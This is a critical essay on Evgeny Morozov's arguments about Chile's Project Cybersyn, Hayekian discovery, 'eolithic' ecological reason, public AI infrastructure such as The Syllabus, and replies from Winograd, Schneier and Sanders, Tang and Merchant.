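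The human role in Cybersyn matters a great deal to Morozov. He told Lima that the system would help decision-makers and leave them the final say, unlike what he calls the "algorithmic state". In the Cenital interview, he added that the decision would follow a political debate.

He also insists that Cybersyn managed companies and did not plan the economy. A Soviet planner decides how much cloth the country will make next year and gives every mill a quota, while a manager needs to know now that one mill is running out of cotton. This distinction protects Cybersyn from the usual objection to Soviet planning, that no central office can know enough to set the quotas. But the distinction blurs when the state owns most of the mills and there isn't enough cotton for all of them, because whoever divides up the cotton is planning. Morozov himself told Cenital that Cybersyn offered a third option, besides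 the market and Soviet planning, that would use "the potential of planning".

Morozov draws on Chile's example to argue for a broader idea of intelligence. He told Lima that in Cybersyn intelligence came from technologies, institutions, laws and people together, while Silicon Valley thinks only of algorithms and data. He also discussed whether a left-wing AI is possible in his Anfibia episode, and he told Bernardes that AI can serve socialist causes but that it would be a very different kind of AI. It would start from the view that intelligence is social, since even a genius depends on upbringing, conversation and schooling. A society would therefore become more intelligent by creating institutions as well as by producing data.

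### How much did Cybersyn achieve?

Project Cybersyn achieved less than its reputation suggests, and Morozov admits much of this. When a transport strike threatened the government in 1972, Flores and his team used the telex network to organise the response, and Morozov credits them with helping Allende survive the crisis. The operations room wasn't ready in time, and nobody ever connected it to the computers and the telex. Flores then rose to higher office, which left Cybersyn without its only protector, and CORFO did everything it could to block the project. Cybersyn was in serious trouble before the coup.

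So the messaging was the part of Cybersyn that proved useful, and it needed good organisation more than clever software. Eden Medina, the historian whose work revived interest in Cybersyn, likewise found that the telex network was its most useful part and that the government never completed the system.

Morozov's claims go well beyond this record. He told Bernardes that Allende's people were building something that could be much more efficient than a market economy, and that Washington was so angry with Allende because Americans feared it. But in the *Página/12* interview, published two days earlier, he said that American analysts who read about the project in 1973 took it for fake news, so they can hardly have feared it. The American telecommunications company ITT had also offered the CIA $1 million to keep Allende out of office in 1970, before Cybersyn existed.

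Morozov is open about wanting a myth for the left. He told Bernardes that its existing ones, the Russian and Chinese revolutions and the Paris Commune, are old. He hopes to turn the Chilean story into a drama series. An unfinished project can inspire people, but a ministry considering copying it would need to know whether it increased factory output.

### Discovery without competition

Hayek's case for markets starts from the idea that nobody knows in advance what people will want or how to make it most cheaply, and that existing knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Competition reveals it. If one of three bakers on a street tries selling rye bread and customers buy it, all three learn something about their customers that no official could have told them, and the other two can copy it or try something else.

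Hayek doesn't promise the best possible result. The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends* quotes a comparison of his ideal state to an English garden, where the gardener sets the general pattern of the beds and leaves the rest to grow. Critics therefore can't refute him just by pointing to market failures, because they have to name something other than the market that makes discoveries.

In Future Histories' *Evgeny Morozov on Discovery Beyond Competition* (2023), Morozov argues that many discovery procedures are superior to market competition and that we should nurture and scale them. Wikipedia is a good example, chosen by Joanna Pope, though the idea is close to Morozov's. Pope, who was an editor at The Syllabus, used it in *After Competition* (2020), a piece of fiction in which an imaginary Morozov looks back from a future society that has lost its obsession with competing.

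Suppose a reader notices that Wikipedia has nothing about a flood in her town and writes a poor article about it. A neighbour corrects the date. An engineer explains why the dam failed, a historian disagrees, and they argue about it on the discussion page. Nobody sets a price or knows at the start who has which information, but they discover that people want the article and who can supply it. Hayek attributes this kind of discovery to competition.

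But Wikipedia is an easier case, because anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds and one person's reading doesn't stop another's. A badly placed chip factory is much harder to undo, and two hospitals can't use the same scanner at once. Buyers who face prices at least have to consider what they would give up. Volunteer encyclopedias can fairly be called "superior", but nobody has shown that the word applies to data centres.

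In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, the socialist theorist Aaron Benanav proposes that investment boards handle the expensive cases. The boards would be made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. Firms would still put forward competing projects, but the boards would choose among them by social results and cost, without expecting a financial return. Benanav complains that Morozov makes this sound as if society had to fix its values in advance. Morozov denies this in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* and points out that he had credited Benanav with seeing that values evolve. Whoever is right, Benanav's proposal gives more detail about who would get the money than a call to nurture and scale does.

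### Brodey's chairs and the stone in the field

Cybersyn's designers wanted to keep the factories running. Warren Brodey and his colleagues in Boston, the subjects of *A Sense of Rebellion*, wanted machines that would help users change their minds about what they wanted. They worked on things like responsive mattresses and chairs. In 2014, Morozov asked Brodey whether the lab's furniture would have tried to find the user's ideal position, as a modern smart bed does. Brodey said that hadn't been the purpose. The lab's members thought people were fickle and always changing, and they didn't see this as a flaw.

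Morozov was looking for early solutionists when he found people who had opposed them. One question on the podcast's website is whether AI could help people develop "new talents and sensibilities" instead of cutting people out. This was the background to his talk about AI's lost futures on *This Machine Kills* in June 2024. Six months later, he developed these ideas into a theory in his lead essay for Boston Review.

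The lab had taken inspiration from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who described two ways of making things. In what Storm called design, a person starts with a goal and picks materials to suit it. In the other, a Stone Age wanderer sees a stone that would make a good spearhead, and only then thinks of making a spear. If the spearhead goes wrong, the stone may still be good for something else. Storm called this second way "eolithism", after stones that people supposedly picked up and used much as they found them.

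Morozov calls the first kind of thinking instrumental reason and says that AI researchers, working for armies and large bureaucracies, mistook it for the whole of intelligence. He calls the second kind ecological reason. He doesn't think a machine can have it, because a machine has no life of its own to give the stone a meaning. But a machine might help people exercise it.

His example is an app he made for learning languages. He can't code, but while playing with one AI service he wondered whether he could connect it to two others, and ChatGPT wrote the program in less than an afternoon. It gave him sixty stories with audio in six languages, built around the words he kept forgetting. He was delighted with the app, but he also listed its problems. The audio service alone cost $99 a month. The companies also had no reason to let him reuse stories already generated for someone else, since they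 earn more when everyone sends a new query. He wants public and shared infrastructure where people could combine thousands of half-finished programs like his.

Cybersyn fits this scheme awkwardly because the essay says it was meant to promote "instrumental and technological reason" as well as deliberation about alternatives. Morozov's example of the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky fits better. Varsavsky wanted to use computers to model several styles of development, including a "creative" and a "people-centric" one, so that citizens could compare the costs and choose.

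### What is wrong with solving problems?

In *Trust Issues*, one of the replies that the magazine published with Morozov's essay, Schneier and Sanders (2024) share much of his dislike of corporate control. But they point out that he used AI for an explicit goal, learning languages, and that it worked. Their concern is trust, because a few companies decide in secret how to train the leading models and what questions the models may answer.

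Terry Winograd made a deeper objection in the same *Boston Review* forum. Flores had moved to California after his release from Pinochet's camps, and he and Winograd created the Coordinator there, a program that made office workers label each message as a request, a promise or an order. In his essay, Morozov treats it as one more tool for reaching set goals, but Winograd answers that it was meant to get people to recognise their commitments to one another. He thinks Morozov leaves out care by contrasting efficiency with play, and quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn", which would also be true of a playful machine.

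Morozov replied that they had misread him. Storm's wanderer still has long-term projects and problems to solve, which is why the stone suggests a spearhead, and care is central to how people respond to such suggestions. This is a better position than the one his critics attacked, but he had invited their reading by writing in the essay that eolithism has no predefined problems and "no fixed goals to pursue". Once the wanderer has goals, the disagreement with Schneier and Sanders is mostly about whether people can revise their goals along the way, which good problem-solvers also do.

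He also said he wanted an "alternative non-AI project" rather than more playful AI. It would use some of the same technologies to help people find more things meaningful. He was tired of seeing adjectives like "democratic" and "socialist" attached to AI, a change from September 2023, when he told Bernardes that socialist AI was possible. His August 2026 essay in Spanish uses the term again and presents AI as a field of collective experimentation where people try out new ways of life.

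### Who would build it?

His practical proposal is for public bodies to start making their own tools, and he offers The Syllabus as proof that they can. Each week its algorithms and human curators sort through academic articles, talks and podcasts that search engines and social networks tend to bury, and pick the best on about sixty topics in six languages. He told Lima that it took only a handful of developers and a very small budget, not 300 engineers or $5 billion, so libraries and museums have no excuse for not building their own tools. He agreed when Cenital's interviewer called it a little Cybersyn of culture.

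The Syllabus shows that a small team can sort good material from bad, but not that many people would leave YouTube for the result. Morozov's answer is to channel attention towards better uses, as Keynesian governments did with investment. But a government that steers what its citizens look at would worry a lot of people, including many on the left.

Cost is the bigger difficulty. Curating articles is cheap, but a leading AI model needs enormous computing power. In Boston Review's *The Plot Against Finance*, Edward Ongweso put the 2024 capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta on AI at $106 billion. Morozov knows that The Syllabus can't solve this problem. He told Cenital that AI is expensive to develop, that it has to be developed publicly, and that Latin American countries should cooperate to pay for it.

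A library could make something like his language app in an afternoon, but the models his app used belonged to companies. Schneier and Sanders cite two models from outside the industry: BLOOM, which a research collaboration trained on public computers in 2022, and SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for the languages of Southeast Asia. They concede that the corporate models have improved very fast. Still, a public body doesn't need the best model to translate forms or answer questions about bus passes, and it can adapt an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train.

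Winograd doubts that government control would be an improvement, given what governments are like. Chile is an awkward example for Morozov because a network that lets a democratic government see what is happening in every factory would let a dictatorship see it too. Chile avoided this only because Cybersyn disappeared after the coup.

Audrey Tang, by contrast, thinks public technology is already working without a socialist revolution. Tang credits India's Agri Stack, for example, with bringing public services and payments to more than a hundred million farmers who had no bank account. Morozov answered that India Stack, the larger programme it belongs to, mainly serves Indian capitalists who would rather not pay Silicon Valley. That may be so, but if even a public tool on that scale doesn't count until the economy around it stops being capitalist, then The Syllabus and the libraries that copy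 it don't count either.

Winograd also asked what "radical political project" could do this today. Morozov called the question challenging and said the answer would resemble the Latin American programmes of the 1970s. It would involve national or regional plans for noncapitalist development, and Kenya's would differ from Guatemala's. He admitted that the United States was "no easy question".

Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, suggested starting much smaller. In 2023 striking Hollywood screenwriters refused to let studios use AI to generate scripts, and won the right to decide how to use it in their own work for the three years of the contract. This took a powerful union, though not a new model or a new state, and Merchant grants that illustrators and copywriters, who often work freelance, are in a weaker position.
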